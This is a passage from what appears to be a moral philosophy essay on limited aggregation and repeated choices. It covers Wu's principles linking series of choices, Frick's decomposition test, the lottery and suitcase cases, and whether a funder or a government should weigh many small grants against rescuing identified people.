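The rescuer who chooses the second group each day saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Always choosing the first group would have saved twice as many of each. If the rescuer could save either all the first groups or all the second groups at once, any sensible limited aggregationist would save the first groups.

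So rejecting a judgment about risk can't solve the whole problem. Wu blames three principles that connect separate choices with a single large one. The first is that a choice in a series should match the same choice made on its own. The second is that a series is right if each choice in it is right. The third is that a series is right only if it would also be right to choose its overall result all at once. Wu argues that these principles, though they sound harmless, together conflict with many other things people believe.

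For example, you might have no preference between coffee and tea, even if one comes with a dollar. On Monday, you can have coffee and a dollar, or tea. On Tuesday, you can have tea and a dollar, or coffee. It seems you may choose tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. But then you end up with one of each and no money, when you could have had one of each and two dollars.

Another example concerns the limits on what morality can demand. If you could spare a hundred people an hour of great pain by suffering for one more second, you would have to do it. But you wouldn't have to suffer for decades, however many people it would help. A long enough series of extra seconds adds up to decades. (Wu equates 20,000 seconds with about five and a half decades, but it is only about five and a half hours. A billion seconds, about 32 years, would make the point.)

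Wu thinks the three principles mix two ways of making decisions over time. On the Immediate Perspective, we consider only what the present choice will affect, including our later options. On this view, the rescuer should save the second group each day. Nothing the rescuer does on Monday will help or harm the people who need rescue on Wednesday, so they give the rescuer no reason on Monday to choose one group over the other. On the Planning Perspective, we consider every result we could reach through the whole series and follow a plan that leads to one of the best. The rescuer should then save the first group each day.

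Horton objects to both perspectives, and Wu adapts the objections to the three-day case. Suppose that on Monday the rescuer could also choose all the first groups at once or all the second groups at once. It would be odd if the rescuer should choose all the first groups when this option is available but save the second groups one by one when it isn't. This counts against the Immediate Perspective. Now suppose the rescuer has a weak heart and may die on Monday night. On the Planning Perspective, whom to save on Monday depends on whether the rescuer will live until Wednesday, which seems just as odd.

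Wu replies that each objection assumes the perspective that the other attacks, so a limited aggregationist can answer by choosing one perspective and keeping to it. This answers the charge of contradiction, but whichever perspective limited aggregationists choose, they still have to accept one of the odd results. Full aggregationists don't, because the two perspectives recommend the same choices under full aggregation.

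Wu also tentatively suggests that the right perspective may depend on who is affected. The separateness of persons may forbid us to combine the reasons for several choices when each choice affects different people, but we may combine them when the choices affect the same people repeatedly. This fits the comparison with nets rather well, because fifty thousand grants give each of the 8 billion people fifty thousand small benefits, and we can add those up without adding one person's benefits to another's. The comparison with rescues is less clear, because each grant benefits the same 8 billion people but leaves a different five to die.

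### Judging a policy by its steps

Frick requires us to justify each stage of a practice to the people it affects at that stage, even if everyone would have welcomed the practice at the start. He calls this the decomposition test, and he applied it to Scanlon's medical experiments.

The test explains what is wrong with the lottery in an example of James Lenman's, which Dougherty reports. A government holds a lottery, gives the winners a benefit and sends the police to kill the losers. If the benefit is large enough and there are few enough losers, the lottery is in everyone's interest before the draw, but the police couldn't justify the killings to the losers.

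Lenman also considered a version with only one human act. An official presses a button, and a machine then holds the draw and kills the losers. The decomposition test can examine only the pressing of the button, and at that point the lottery is still in everyone's interest. Yet replacing the police with a machine can hardly make the killing acceptable. The missing vial raises the same difficulty, because loading the wheel is a single act and nobody knows at that point who will go without.

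The test also makes Frick's defence of Vaccine 2 less appealing, because a later step can rule out a policy that is best for everyone at the start. Frick can reply that the Pareto principle applies to single acts and not to whole policies, but then we would sometimes have to refuse a policy that every affected person wants us to adopt.

Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, describes a related problem. Three people are trapped in suitcases, two on a trolley track and one on a footbridge. A runaway trolley will kill the two on the track unless you topple the third suitcase from the bridge to stop it. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so toppling it lowers each person's chance of death from two thirds to one third. If you believe that you may kill one person to save others only when doing so is in everyone's interest, you will topple the suitcase now, but you would refuse once you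 knew who was on the bridge.

In one version, you can topple it at noon, which will leave the two survivors mildly traumatised, or wait until one o'clock, when everyone will know who is where. Toppling it then would save the same two people without the trauma. But you know that you would refuse at one o'clock, so you act at noon, and the survivors suffer only because you couldn't rely on yourself later. This result comes from deciding what to do now by predicting what we will do later. Kowalczyk directs the argument at views about killing, but likens the decomposition test to this method of choice.

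A funder who follows Frick could face the same problem. Suppose nobody will know until tomorrow who the five are. Today, committing to the grant is better for everyone by about half a second of life. Tomorrow, the funder will have to rescue the five. The funder should therefore commit today, even if everyone loses a quarter of a second of life that they could have kept if the funder had made the grant tomorrow.

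Whether the programme passes the test also depends on how the funder pays for it. If the funder makes a million grants one after another, and five known people need the money to survive each time, then every grant fails. But suppose the funder spends the whole billion dollars at once, before anyone knows which five million people will need rescue. Each person then has a one-in-1,600 chance of dying for lack of a rescue and a one-in-1,000 chance of dying for lack of the programme. The programme passes because it is a single act that is in everyone's interest.

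### A private funder and a government

A private funder may judge a million grants together if one decision settles all of them, but must then group the alternatives in the same way. Comparing two weeks of life for everyone with the deaths of five people would be a mistake, because the money that buys those two weeks could have rescued five million. Someone with only a thousand dollars to give also can't claim the whole programme's effect for that donation, because other donors' grants will reduce the risk whether or not this donor joins them.

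Grouping the grants also can't help much if the choice of group is arbitrary. A funder who discounts first could reach either answer about nets by deciding on $49 million or $50 million at a time. Lee-Stronach's donor, who did more good by giving in monthly instalments, had a similar problem. On Francis's theory, the choice between the grant and the rescue is the same at every scale, so the funder has no reason to divide the budget one way rather than another. This is an advantage of deciding relevance by the harm that may follow, at least when everyone on both sides faces death.

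The case for judging the grants together is stronger when a government decides. Dougherty sets governments aside by assuming that the chooser isn't acting in an institutional role. Francis credits Otsuka with suggesting that even people who refuse to add up claims might let a government protect the New Yorkers rather than the Texans, since a policy of saving the greater expected number could be in everyone's interest beforehand. This extends Taurek's reasoning about the coast guard to a risk that will probably never come true. A government also makes many decisions for the same population over many years, so its citizens come closer to taking turns in the way Parfit's argument requires.

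However, citizens who already know that they are ill have no such reason to agree. A government also answers mainly to its own citizens. The programme would avert eight million expected deaths worldwide, but only 80,000 of them in a country of 80 million people. If the same billion dollars could instead rescue 100,000 people in that country, citizens who didn't know whether they would need rescue should prefer the rescues, even though the programme would avert eighty times as many expected deaths worldwide. To justify the programme to them, the government would have to appeal to the claims of people in other countries, or persuade those countries to share the cost.
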